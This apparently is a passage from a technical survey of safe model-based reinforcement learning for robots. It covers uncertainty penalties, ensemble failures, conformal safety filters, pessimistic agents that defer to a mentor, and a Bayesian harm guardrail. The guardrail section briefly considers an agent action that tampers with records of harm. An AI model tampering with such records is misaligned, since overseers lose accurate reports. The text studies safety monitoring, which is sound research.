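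The practical version uses an ensemble of neural networks, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it. Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies on five simulated tasks with slightly wrong physics, then continued training with the correct physics. SOOPER's measured costs, each averaged over 128 runs, stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and it earned at least as much reward as any rival that also stayed within the limit. On a real remote-controlled race car, across five random seeds, it roughly doubled the fallback policy's reward and stayed within the limit throughout training.

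In another test, the robot had to reach a smaller goal than the one its fallback policy had trained on. Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with an earlier method, SAILR, which they gave a hand-written backup that brakes. Both methods started learning from the same policy and met the limit, but SAILR learned more slowly. The braking backup may not be the only reason, because the two methods also differ in when they intervene. Wendl and colleagues also criticise another method, MASE, for assuming an emergency stop that can in effect stop time in any state.

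### The data trap

A cautious planner can permanently reject a safe plan because it never collects the data that would show the plan is safe. In the CAP example, suppose the plan with an uncertainty of 4 is a shortcut and the plan with an uncertainty of 1 is a detour. With a penalty weight of 1, only the detour passes, so the robot takes it in every episode and learns more about it. The uncertainty about the shortcut stays at 4, because only driving there, or somewhere similar, would reduce it. The robot therefore keeps rejecting the shortcut even if its true cost is 7, well within the limit of 10.

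CAP's adaptive weight can let the shortcut pass after enough low-cost episodes, whether or not the shortcut is safe. It is safer to collect informative data on routes that already pass. If the robot drives the part of the detour closest to the shortcut, the data may reduce its uncertainty about the shortcut as well as the detour.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) devotes a separate phase of training to enlarging the set of policies known to be safe. For a fixed number of episodes, the robot ignores the reward and runs whichever policy in the set leads through the states where the model is most uncertain. After each episode, the method updates the model and adds new policies to the set. The robot starts to maximise reward only after this phase ends. Methods that pursue reward from the start can get stuck, because the best policy may lie outside the initial set and they do nothing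 specifically to enlarge it.

A new policy π joins the set if it is close enough to some safe policy π′:

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

P is the highest cost of π′ in any plausible model, and D limits how much more π could cost, given how far its actions differ from those of π′. With a gap of a between the actions at every step, D is at most

T · (L_c a + T · C_max · L_f a/σ),

where L_c and L_f limit how quickly the cost and the motion change with the action. For eight steps, noise of 0.1 and all other constants equal to 1, D is 648a. If π′ is 1 below the limit, the new actions may differ by only about 0.0015, on a scale where actions often run from −1 to 1. As and colleagues use a different, practical version for large systems. They report far fewer violations than rival methods on standard benchmarks, but Wendl and colleagues object that the robot can perform arbitrarily badly during the exploration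 phase. SOOPER instead adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward, so that it explores while learning the task.

Wendl and colleagues also prove that SOOPER's average loss of reward, compared with the best safe policy, eventually shrinks to zero, but their bound is of little practical use. With a squared-exponential kernel, four state variables, two action variables and all hidden constants set to 1, the bound falls below 1 only after roughly 10¹²⁰ episodes.

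Vignola and colleagues turn exploration into a constraint. Besides being safe in every sampled model, a policy must pass through enough uncertainty in each episode. If J_s(π) is the total uncertainty along its predicted path, the condition is

J_s(π) ≥ d_σ.

If the most rewarding safe policy is already informative enough, the constraint on informativeness has no effect. Otherwise the robot has to choose a more informative policy that is also safe. If no safe policy is informative enough, there is little left to learn from safe behaviour, so the method drops this constraint and returns the most rewarding safe policy.

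For a result within ε of the best reward, the theorem sets the threshold to

d_σ = ε σ_w / (2 G T β),

where G is the highest reward or cost per step. With ε = 0.1, σ_w = 0.1, G = 1, T = 8 and β = 2.5, it is 0.00025 for a whole episode, so exploration would continue until the model was almost perfect. In practice, Vignola and colleagues tune the threshold by hand. If it is too high, no policy meets it and exploration ends early. If it is too low, learning can take longer. On a simulated pendulum, their method found a good policy faster than ActSafe with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

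### Safe regions that stay out of reach

These methods guarantee a good result only among policies that the robot can reach through a series of safe ones. Suppose a hazard lies straight ahead, and the robot can avoid it only by steering at least 20° to the left or right. If it starts with a safe route on the left, it can try smaller and smaller angles until it reaches 20°. But it can't continue gradually to the right-hand side without steering into the hazard, even if the route there is faster.

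Vignola and colleagues make this a condition of their theorem, which compares the result only with policies connected to the initial safe set by a continuous path of safe policies. The robot may still discover the right-hand route if the model learns enough about the right from data on the left for the route to pass the test directly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. A stricter safety margin makes the problem worse because it can cut a connection that exists in reality. For example, a robot 40 cm wide can just fit through a 60 cm gap with a margin of 10 cm on each side, but not with a margin of 11 cm.

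*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) can reach some of these separate regions. It first learns which states a known backup policy can still rescue the robot from. The robot can then try a policy that might be unsafe, and the backup takes over if the robot reaches the edge of those states. If a trial finishes without a rescue, the method adds the new policy to the safe set and explores from there. Under certain assumptions, it finds the best safe policy overall and avoids failures with high probability. Baumann and colleagues tested it on a real pendulum attached to a rotating arm. The method can't reach a region if every way into it passes through states where no backup works, as when the robot would have to jump across a ditch.

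## Hazards that none of the models contains

Every guarantee so far holds only if the real system lies in or near the set of models the planner uses. Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one sampled function is close to the true dynamics. Ma and colleagues assume that the penalty is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action. The guarantee for a conformal margin requires new errors to arise in the same way as the recorded ones. All these methods also need a cost function that accounts for the danger, because a planner that predicts a collision perfectly may still cause it if the function assigns collisions no cost.

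The table lists five ways in which these conditions fail, and whether more caution of the usual kinds would help.

| What goes wrong | Larger ensemble | Higher κ | Wider margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models share an error | only against errors they don't share | only where the models still disagree | yes, if it exceeds the error |
| Nobody measures a relevant variable | no | only if the charge includes predicted noise | yes, if it covers the variable's worst value |
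| The cost function leaves out a hazard | no | only while the hazard is unfamiliar | no |
| The harm comes after the end of the plan | no | no | only if it grows with the distance to safety |
| The dynamics change after training | no | only by making all plans more cautious | yes, if it covers the change |

### Errors that all the models share

RCE rejects a plan if any model predicts harm, so its protection depends on how often at least one model detects a hazard. Suppose each of five models detects one kind of hazard with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, so the planner detects it 83% of the time. If their errors coincide, the planner detects it only 30% of the time, the same as with one model.

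| Models | Errors independent | Errors coincide | Errors coincide for half of the hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 30% | 57% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 30% | 65% |

In the last column, no number of models can raise the detection rate above 65%.

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) gives one reason why ensemble members make the same errors. Training on limited data requires regularisation, which favours simple functions, so all members miss the same complicated details. In the paper's example, the true curve oscillates rapidly in a region with almost no noise. The ensemble has not yet learned the curve there, but its members disagree little, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty is low where the prediction is wrong.

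The networks in this example also predict too much noise in that region, because their noise estimates include their own error. This gives some protection to a planner that allows for the total variance. The effect on UPSi, the safety filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues, would be mixed. The extra noise would widen its tube, but it would also make the certainty test easier to pass, because that test compares predicted noise with disagreement.

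*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the expected disagreement between an ensemble's members falls to zero as training continues, however many members there are. The real uncertainty stays the same, because it depends only on the problem and the data. Suppose the data leave open whether an event has a probability of 10% or 90%. If the ensemble reflected this doubt, half of its members would predict 10% and half 90%, but fully trained members would all predict the same value.

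The paper also analyses linear models with more parameters than data points. Their disagreement doesn't vanish, but its size depends on the scale of the random starting weights. If those weights are ten times too small, the estimated variance is 100 times too small, even with the same data.

Vakalis provides evidence that training from different random seeds may not produce even one accurate model. The experiment used three models of the simulated Cheetah, all LeWorldModels, which learn from video without rewards. Each had to predict how a brief change in a motor command would alter the speed of the torso five steps later. All three did worse than simply guessing that the change would have no effect. Vakalis didn't check whether their wrong predictions agreed with one another. Even disagreement wouldn't be enough for a worst-case test, which needs at least one model that is close to the truth.

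Five models of another type all did better, and only one of three LeWorldModels did as badly on a task where a robotic finger spins an object.

Raising κ does little against a shared error, because κ multiplies an uncertainty estimate that is already too low. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement shrank while the error grew. They suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot solve this problem, and they think the cause lies in how their models learn to represent images.

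### A variable nobody measures

Suppose a robot stops after 12 cm on a dry floor and 20 cm on a wet one, but no sensor distinguishes the two. If 10% of the recorded stops were on wet floors, a network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 12.8 cm, for every stop. With enough data, all members of an ensemble converge to this value, so their disagreement vanishes.

The wet floor looks like noise in the data. A probabilistic network would predict a standard deviation of 2.4 cm, so a planner that allows for two standard deviations would expect the robot to stop within 17.6 cm. On a wet floor, the robot could end up 2.4 cm inside a hazard. The error also persists, unlike ordinary noise, because a floor that is wet at one stop will probably be wet at the next. The robot can therefore fail repeatedly in the same room.

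A conformal margin has the same weakness. If only 2% of the recorded stops were on wet floors, a 95% margin would usually be too small for those stops, and the permitted failures would all happen on wet floors. Allowing 20 cm everywhere protects the robot but wastes 8 cm on every dry floor. A model that takes recent history as input could infer that the floor is wet from one unusually long stop, but only after that stop.

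A model can also lose a variable after a sensor has measured it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it. A delay in carrying out the next action can then leave the robot too little time to stop.

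Wang and colleagues also point out that a state can contain enough information for the task but too little for safety. Two situations may yield the same reward but differ in a detail that makes one of them dangerous. A model that learns only what is needed to plan for reward may discard that detail. MuZero, which plans without reconstructing its observations, is one such model.

Accurate reward predictions can therefore hide other errors. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, another model that learns from rewards, on the Cheetah task. The sizes with larger errors in predicted motion tended to earn less reward (rank correlation −0.90), but the error in predicted reward was small for all five. The largest was nearly the best at predicting reward but the worst at predicting motion. Results from one model on one task are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that checking reward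 predictions isn't enough.

### A hazard without a cost label

Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning, has a navigation task with a vase in the scene. At the first level of difficulty, hitting the vase adds nothing to the cost, and the same is true in *multi goal*, a version with several robots. A planner with a perfect model of motion will drive into the vase whenever that is the fastest way to the goal, and no one can tell from the measured cost how often this happens.

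Neither a larger ensemble nor wider margins around the labelled hazards would protect the vase, because it has no cost in any of the models.

If the robot has never touched a vase and the model can't predict what would happen, a penalty for uncertainty may keep the robot away from the vase at first. But every collision adds data and lowers the penalty, so the robot becomes less careful about the vase as it learns. Only a cost function that includes the vase solves the problem.

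A cost function can also measure the wrong aspect of a danger. Ma and colleagues use speed as the cost in their running task, to represent the damage robots can do to themselves through over-exertion. A robot that falls on its head at low speed stays within the cost limit.

### Harm after the end of the plan

Suppose a drone flies out over water and earns a reward for every step that takes it further from its base. Its battery lasts 100 steps, so after step 50 it can no longer get back. A planner that looks eight steps ahead doesn't predict the empty battery until step 92, which is 42 steps too late.

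This happens even if every model is perfect and the uncertainty is zero, so neither a larger ensemble nor a higher κ gives an earlier warning. A fixed battery reserve of 10% moves the warning to step 82, which is still too late. The reserve has to grow with the distance from the base. Requiring each plan to end in a terminal set of states from which the drone can still return would enforce this.

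Planning 100 steps ahead would also reveal the problem, but prediction errors accumulate over that many steps. Ma and colleagues planned only 12 steps ahead for the racing car.

A terminal set depends on the models too. If a headwind on the way home doubles battery use and no model includes the wind, the planner will calculate step 50 as the last safe moment to turn around, when it is actually step 33.

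### A car that moves faster than in training

Worn brakes, a heavy load or an icy road can make an accurate model wrong after training. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested this with a simple simulated car that must steer around obstacles. Cao and Bansal trained a world model, a learned dynamics model that works from camera images, on 1,500 drives. They then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times faster than in training.

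The car used several versions of a safety filter. Each relies on a learned value V, which estimates how safe the car will remain if it does its best to avoid failure. A negative V means failure is unavoidable. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and switches to a safety policy if that state's V is at or below a threshold δ.

One of the filters, UNISafe, uses an ensemble to detect unfamiliar states and treats them as unsafe. Its disagreement score stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit the obstacle. Cao and Bansal also mapped the score across positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone, probably because the positions and headings were familiar and only the effect of driving had changed. All members had learned the old speed, so adding more members trained on the same drives would not have helped.

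Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts the threshold when consecutive value estimates are inconsistent. Its score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and the car crashed. The value function was trained on rollouts in the wrong model, so its estimates could be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

A higher κ would raise the penalty both inside and outside the zone. A wider margin could work. If the model predicts 10 cm per step and the car moves 15 cm, the error after eight steps is 40 cm. But without the zone's location, the planner would have to leave a 40 cm margin everywhere.

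### How quiet episodes remove CAP's charge

A planner can avoid this permanent caution by adapting to what the robot experiences. CAP changes κ after each episode according to the measured cost, but this rule can remove the protection before a rare hazard appears.

Suppose κ starts at 10, the learning rate α is 0.05, the cost limit C is 10, and an ordinary episode costs 2. Each episode then changes κ by

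0.05 × (2 − 10) = −0.4,

and after 25 quiet episodes κ is 0. If the robot now comes to an icy patch where the model is very uncertain, the planner multiplies that uncertainty by zero. It takes the same plan that it would take with no charge at all.

If the accident brings the cost of that episode to 50, κ rises by 2, and five more quiet episodes bring it back to 0. In the long run, κ can stay above zero only if such accidents happen in at least one episode out of six. At that rate the average cost is 10, exactly the limit, so the rule is working as designed, but it can't prepare the robot for rarer hazards.

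The decay can be even faster in practice. With the Adam optimiser, κ changes by roughly the learning rate at each update if the gaps keep the same sign. At the learning rate of 0.1 that Ma and colleagues list for the running robot, κ would fall from its starting value of 1 to 0 after about ten consecutive episodes with costs below the limit, even if only slightly below.

An engineer can set a minimum for κ above zero, which keeps some of the charge but gives up reward in the quiet episodes.

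### Adaptive conformal inference

CAP reacts to cost, so it often responds after the harm has already happened. Prediction error can give an earlier warning, because the robot can compare each prediction with the next observation even when nothing goes wrong. Cao and Bansal use adaptive conformal inference to turn these errors into a margin. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced this method for data that change over time.

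An ordinary conformal margin uses a fixed failure rate α. The adaptive method uses a working rate α_t, which starts at α and changes after every step:

α_(t+1) = α_t + η(α − miss_t).

Here miss_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. The next margin is the 1 − α_(t+1) quantile of the recorded errors.

Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and η = 0.05. Each miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each step without a miss raises the rate by 0.01. The rate stays level when one step in five is a miss, which is the target. Five misses in a row lower it from 0.2 to 0, where the margin becomes infinite.

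This behaviour leads to a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data:

1. If α_t falls below 0, the margin is infinite, so there are no further misses and α_t rises again.
2. If α_t rises above 1, the method counts every step as a miss, so α_t falls again.
3. α_t therefore always stays between −η and 1 + η.
4. After T steps, α_t has changed by η times the difference between the expected number of misses, αT, and the actual number. Since the total change has a limit, so does this difference.

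Dividing by T gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α, 1 − α) + η)/(Tη).

With Cao and Bansal's values, the right side is 17/T, so the share of misses is within 17 percentage points of the target after 100 steps and within 1.7 points after 1,000.

The guarantee covers only the average over time, so a miss can still come at the worst moment. The method also keeps that average on target partly by using infinite margins, which would make every plan fail. A larger η adapts faster, but Gibbs and Candès note that it also makes the margin swing between too wide and too narrow. They used η = 0.005 to predict how much stock prices would fluctuate. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed failure rate failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to its 90% target.

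### Widening the search when predictions fail

The filter of Cao and Bansal works with the world model's internal states, which are lists of numbers that summarise the camera images. At each step it does the following:

1. Infer the current internal state from the new observation and measure its distance from the state predicted one step earlier. This distance is the prediction error.
2. Add the error to the record, update α_t and compute the margin q.
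3. Predict the next internal state under the proposed action.
4. Search all internal states within a distance q of this prediction for the lowest V.
5. Take the proposed action if the lowest V is above δ. Otherwise use the safety policy.

When predictions are accurate, q is small and the filter rarely intervenes unnecessarily. When they fail, the filter checks more distant states and finds lower values of V.

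The search could reach internal states that don't correspond to anything physical if it goes far from the prediction, so the researchers cap q at q_max. For each run in a recorded set, they find the error that most of its steps stay below, then choose q_max so that this value is below it for most runs. The filter starts with q = q_max because it has no errors to go by yet.

In the car experiment, the prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone. The filter intervened early and steered the car away from the obstacle. This example drive illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often the filter prevents a crash.

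### A simulated arm and a real one

Cao and Bansal ran a quantitative test with a simulated Franka Panda, a common research robot arm. The arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which had failed. A separate learned policy proposed the actions.

When the model had only its natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures of all the methods and a similar success rate. The researchers then made the model worse by changing the length of its time step or delaying its observations. Under these changes, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or LatentSafe, a filter that doesn't adapt. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled without finishing the task.

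The new filter also left more episodes unfinished after the changes. The safety policy could pull the arm back from the vase, but nobody had trained the task policy to continue from there. An unfinished episode is still better than a broken vase, since the arm can try again.

The hardware test used a real Franka arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. An attempt fails if the tomato lands outside the bin. The world model learned from 350 successful and 150 failed attempts. For the test, the researchers replayed recorded actions under three conditions:

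- **Familiar throws** came from the same distribution as the training data.
- **Forceful throws** suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan.
- **Delayed observations** reached the world model ten steps late, which is two thirds of a second for a controller that runs 15 times a second.

Each condition had 20 recordings of failed attempts and 20 of successful ones, for 120 replays in total across the conditions. Running each replay with four filters gave 480 runs. The failed attempts show how often a filter can rescue the robot, and the successful ones show whether it intervenes unnecessarily.

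All four filters rescued many of the familiar throws. On forceful throws, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter had high rescue rates. With delayed observations, the new filter still rescued many attempts, twice as many as the next best filter. In one of these runs, UNISafe's ensemble score again stayed below its threshold even though the prediction error was high.

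With 20 failed attempts per condition, a rescue rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so small differences between filters could easily be due to chance. The replays also can't show what a live policy would do after an intervention, because the recorded actions don't respond to it. In the simulated test, where the policy did respond, UNISafe often stalled.

The new filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others. That fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second.

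### What prediction error reveals too late or not at all

The filter reacts only after an error has appeared, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge. Suppose the car moves 15 cm per step in the slippery zone, needs 60 cm to turn away from an obstacle, and takes two steps to detect the problem. It then travels 30 cm before the filter intervenes. If the zone begins 100 cm before the obstacle, the car has 70 cm left and can avoid it, but if the zone begins 80 cm before, only 50 cm remain and the car crashes.

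They also state that the method gives no formal guarantee of safety. Their theorem limits only how often the prediction error exceeds the capped margin. With the hardware settings, the limit for a run of T steps is

0.2 + 0.25 + 17/T,

where 0.25 allows for errors above q_max. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, this means that the error exceeds the margin on at most 56% of the steps, and even that holds only with a probability of at least 75%. The settings for the simulated arm give a limit of 41% for a run of the same length, with a probability of at least 95%.

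The theorem also assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. The filter can break this assumption, because its safety policy may take actions that the calibration runs don't contain. Even when the real next state lies within the margin, the filter evaluates it with a value function trained on the inaccurate model.

The distance between internal states may also be a poor measure of danger. In the three models that failed Vakalis's test, the overall change in internal state pointed in nearly the right direction (its cosine similarity to the real change was 0.85 to 0.89). Only the part that encoded torso speed was badly wrong. It was nearly perpendicular to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A monitor that measures the total distance could miss such an error. Cao and Bansal used a different type of model, so this may not apply to theirs.

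Some hazards cause no prediction error before the harm occurs. A hidden obstacle causes none until it comes into view or the robot hits it. An unlabelled vase may never cause any, because if the robot knocks it over exactly as the model predicted, the error is zero and the filter narrows its margin.

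## Guarding against the unfamiliar and testing the result

A planner can't predict a hazard that none of its models contains, but it can sometimes detect that the robot is about to do something new. It can then treat every unfamiliar state as a failure. Alternatively, it can plan for a very large set of possible worlds, including some in which a new event ends in disaster, and hand control to a mentor when every option looks bad. Neither method requires anyone to list the hazards in advance.

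### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) introduced UNISafe, the ensemble filter that missed the faster car in Cao and Bansal's test, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. To illustrate the danger of unfamiliar situations, they use a world model trained on data in which a simulated car never enters a certain hazard. When the model predicts what happens if the car drives into the hazard, the predicted car jumps to a safe place elsewhere, because the model tends to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar ones. A filter that checks only the predicted state therefore fails to detect the danger.

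UNISafe therefore checks the step itself, meaning the current state together with the proposed action:

1. Train the world model, then train a separate ensemble of probabilistic networks to predict its next internal state.
2. Compute a score u for each step from the ensemble's disagreement.
3. Set a threshold ε from recorded trajectories that played no part in training.
4. Count a state as a failure if a classifier recognises a known failure or if u is above ε.
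5. Using this definition, train a safety value V and a safety policy on rollouts in the world model.
6. In operation, replace the proposed action with the safety policy's if u is above ε or V is too low.

V accounts for future states, so the filter can intervene before the robot reaches the edge of the familiar region. If even the safety policy's action scores above ε, the robot halts and a human has to take over.

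The score is the entropy of the members' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If all K members predict the same noise σ for a single variable, it reduces to

u = −log( (1/K²) Σ exp(−(μ_i − μ_j)²/(4σ²)) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of members i and j. For the five networks that predicted stopping distances of 10 to 14 cm, u is 0.59 with 1 cm of predicted noise, 0.10 with 3 cm and 1.61 with 0.1 cm. Ordinary noise therefore doesn't trigger the filter. But the score also drops where the networks predict too much noise because they fit the data badly.

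Seo and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction. For each held-out trajectory, they find the score that 95% of its steps stay below. With 100 trajectories and a failure rate of 5%, the threshold is the 96th smallest of these scores. A new trajectory of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its steps exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar behaviour, but it doesn't measure how many unfamiliar states the filter will catch, because the calibration data contain none.

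### Results with a car and a robot arm

In the first test, the hazard was the area beyond a line on either side of the map, and none of the 1,000 training drives had crossed those lines. The researchers knew the car's true dynamics, so they could check in every state whether the filter was right.

| Threshold | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states detected |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
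| 0.3 higher | 98% | 43% |
| 0.3 lower | 85% | 96% |

A detector that measured only how familiar the predicted state was accepted 99% of the safe states but detected 56% of the unsafe ones. This supports checking steps instead of predicted states. The evidence for the particular score is weaker, since the plain variance of the ensemble's means accepted 88% of the safe states and detected 97% of the unsafe ones.

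In this test, everything unfamiliar within the map was also dangerous. In another test, an obstacle stood in the centre, and the area outside the map was unfamiliar but harmless, so Seo and colleagues used the simulator's record of the car's true position to switch off the penalty there. A real robot has no such record to help it tell harmless novelty from danger.

In the second, harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. Each method started from 1,000 random positions.

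| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe (known failures only) | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with plain variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one attempt in five still failed. The paper reports UNISafe's failure rate as the lowest, although the version with plain variance failed two percentage points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. But that version left 20 percentage points more tasks unfinished, which is too large a difference to be due to chance, so UNISafe's own score is the better choice here.

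A filter trained only on successful attempts, so that every failure was unfamiliar to it, failed 28% of the time. Detecting unfamiliar situations therefore works best when combined with examples of known failures.

Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, using 720 recorded attempts for training. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, fewer toppled it again with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. The robot kept working when the target block's colour changed, but stopped when the camera images were very different from the training data.

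The filter's stated limits include that it does not guarantee zero failures, that the robot must start in a familiar and safe state, and that the prediction for a familiar step can still be wrong. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) reuses UNISafe's uncertainty margin and also trains against disturbances that shift the predicted next state.

### When most of the world is unfamiliar

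A filter that rejects unfamiliar states can stop a robot from working at all. In Cao and Bansal's simulated arm test, UNISafe often stalled because it kept flagging states as unfamiliar. Suppose a grasp requires ten consecutive steps without an intervention, and the filter flags each step independently. The arm completes about 60% of its grasps if the filter flags 5% of steps, but only about one in a thousand if it flags half of the steps.

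More data can relieve this if the robot can collect it safely. Dyna-SAuR, a method from Frauenknecht and colleagues, also counts leaving the region of low model uncertainty as a failure. It trains a filter policy that replaces each proposed action with the closest one predicted to remain safe. The robot collects data under this filter, retraining the model enlarges the region of low uncertainty, and the filter becomes less restrictive. They report a hundred times fewer failures than methods that only limit average cost, though without a rigorous guarantee. The approach still needs initial data and a familiar region large enough to start from.

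### Planning for worlds in which any new event is a disaster

An ensemble protects against a hazard only if at least one member predicts it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, avoid this condition by choosing a set of world models so large that it contains a model for every hazard of a very broad kind. Each model has a prior weight, which is its probability before any data, and a posterior weight, which also reflects how well it has predicted the observations so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, their agent does the following:

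1. Collect the most probable models until their total posterior weight exceeds β.
2. For each policy, find the lowest expected reward that any collected model predicts. Choose the policy for which this worst case is highest, and call its value Y.
3. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posterior weights. Compute the reward X that this mentor would earn in this world.
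4. If X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount, or if Y is 0, let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise follow the chosen policy.

The mentor can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. If four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and β is 0.95, the agent plans for the first three.

Now take any event E that has never happened, such as a robot knocking over a vase. Let μ be the true world and μ_E a world that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Write w(μ_E) for the prior weight of μ_E. The theorem states that the probability of the agent ever causing E for the first time by its own action is at most

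(1 − β)/w(μ_E).

The proof has four steps.

1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E predict exactly the same observations. No data can separate them, so the ratio of their weights never changes.
2. As long as μ_E is among the collected models, any policy that would now cause E has a worst case of 0.
3. If another policy has a worst case above 0, the agent prefers it. If none has, then Y = 0 and the mentor decides.
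4. The agent can therefore cause E only if the weight of μ_E falls to 1 − β or below. The probability that the true world's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c, and the weight of μ_E falls in proportion. Setting c = w(μ_E)/(1 − β) gives the bound.

Nobody has to describe E or even recognise it when it happens. The agent also avoids harmless new events. It doesn't stop acting altogether, because the collected set is finite and leaves out disaster models with very little weight. The theorem doesn't apply to events that have already happened or rule out the mentor causing E.

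### What the prior has to contain

If w(μ_E) is 0.001, keeping the risk to 1% requires β = 0.99999. If the prior gives weight 2^(−n) to a model whose shortest description takes n bits, and μ_E takes 100 bits, the same risk limit requires β to be within about 10⁻³² of 1.

Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act first can raise the weight of the true world before the agent takes over. But the first step of the proof shows that uneventful data can't raise the weight of μ_E relative to μ. If the prior makes the disastrous version a thousand times less likely than the true one, its weight never exceeds about 0.001, however long the mentor demonstrates.

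The guarantee holds only if the set of models contains the true world and, for every event E the guarantee is meant to cover, the model μ_E. Five neural networks fitted to the same recordings don't meet this condition, because their training doesn't make any of them predict disaster after an event missing from the recordings.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero, but they give no rate for either. In their example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives twice as much reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more often. They acknowledge that computing the agent is practical only for very simple sets of models.

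### Bounding the harm of a single action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar mathematics for a guardrail that accepts or rejects one action at a time. Each theory of the world predicts the probability that an action will cause harm. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts.

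Suppose the guardrail rejects actions with a harm probability above 10%, and three theories disagree about an action:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted harm | Kept at α = 0.2? | Kept at α = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0% | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2% | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | 50% | no | yes |

The action passes with α = 0.2, where the estimate is 2%, but fails with α = 0.05, where the estimate is 50%. It would also pass under the weighted average over all three theories, which is 5.6%.

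If the true theory has prior weight P and α is below δP, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true harm probability for any action. This holds even when the data are not independent. For independent data, a simpler rule uses the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. Its estimate is an upper bound on the true harm probability after enough observations, but the result gives no figure for how many are needed.

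Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. With only 1,024 theories, a computer could calculate every weight. When α was near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Lowering α to near 0 made it reject almost all actions, and the agent earned little reward. Since each theory had a prior weight of 1/1,024, a guarantee with δ = 5% requires α below 0.00005, which is close to the values at which the guardrail rejected almost all actions.

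A limit on the risk of each action also lets the total risk build up. If every action in a 25-step game has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%, even if the guardrail's probability estimates are exactly right.

| | Cohen and Hutter | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | none needed | a harm variable that each theory can predict |
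| Worlds that need positive prior weight | the true one and its disastrous version for each event | the true one |
| Setting for a risk of at most δ | β ≥ 1 − δ·w(μ_E) | α < δP |
| If no action passes | the mentor acts | no action remains, and the game ended |
| Computation | only for very simple sets of models | exact for 1,024 theories, unsolved for large sets |

The guardrail needs a harm variable, so the problem of the unlabelled vase returns. Data about harm can also be wrong. The theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same data while the records are correct, so observations can't show which theory is right. Bengio and colleagues note that a small enough α keeps both theories, so the guardrail can still reject an action that would tamper with the records. The open problems they list include the computation needed for the weights, errors in approximating them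 and excessive caution.

### A test for a finished planner

No practical planner meets all the conditions of these theorems, so an engineer has to test it. Wang and colleagues warn against inferring safety from prediction accuracy alone, because errors affect behaviour only through the planner's choices. The test therefore has to run the whole system:

1. **Fix the planner.** Choose the models, κ, the margin and the fallback policy before the test begins.
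2. **Run simpler versions on the same starting states.** One version replaces the ensemble's maximum with its mean, and another sets κ to 0. All versions should use the same trained models. Check first that the tests disagree on some plans, since a cost limit that works like a limit of zero can hide the difference between maximum and mean.
3. **Count every outcome.** Report successes, violations and unfinished tasks separately, along with the share of plans rejected and how often the fallback policy acted.
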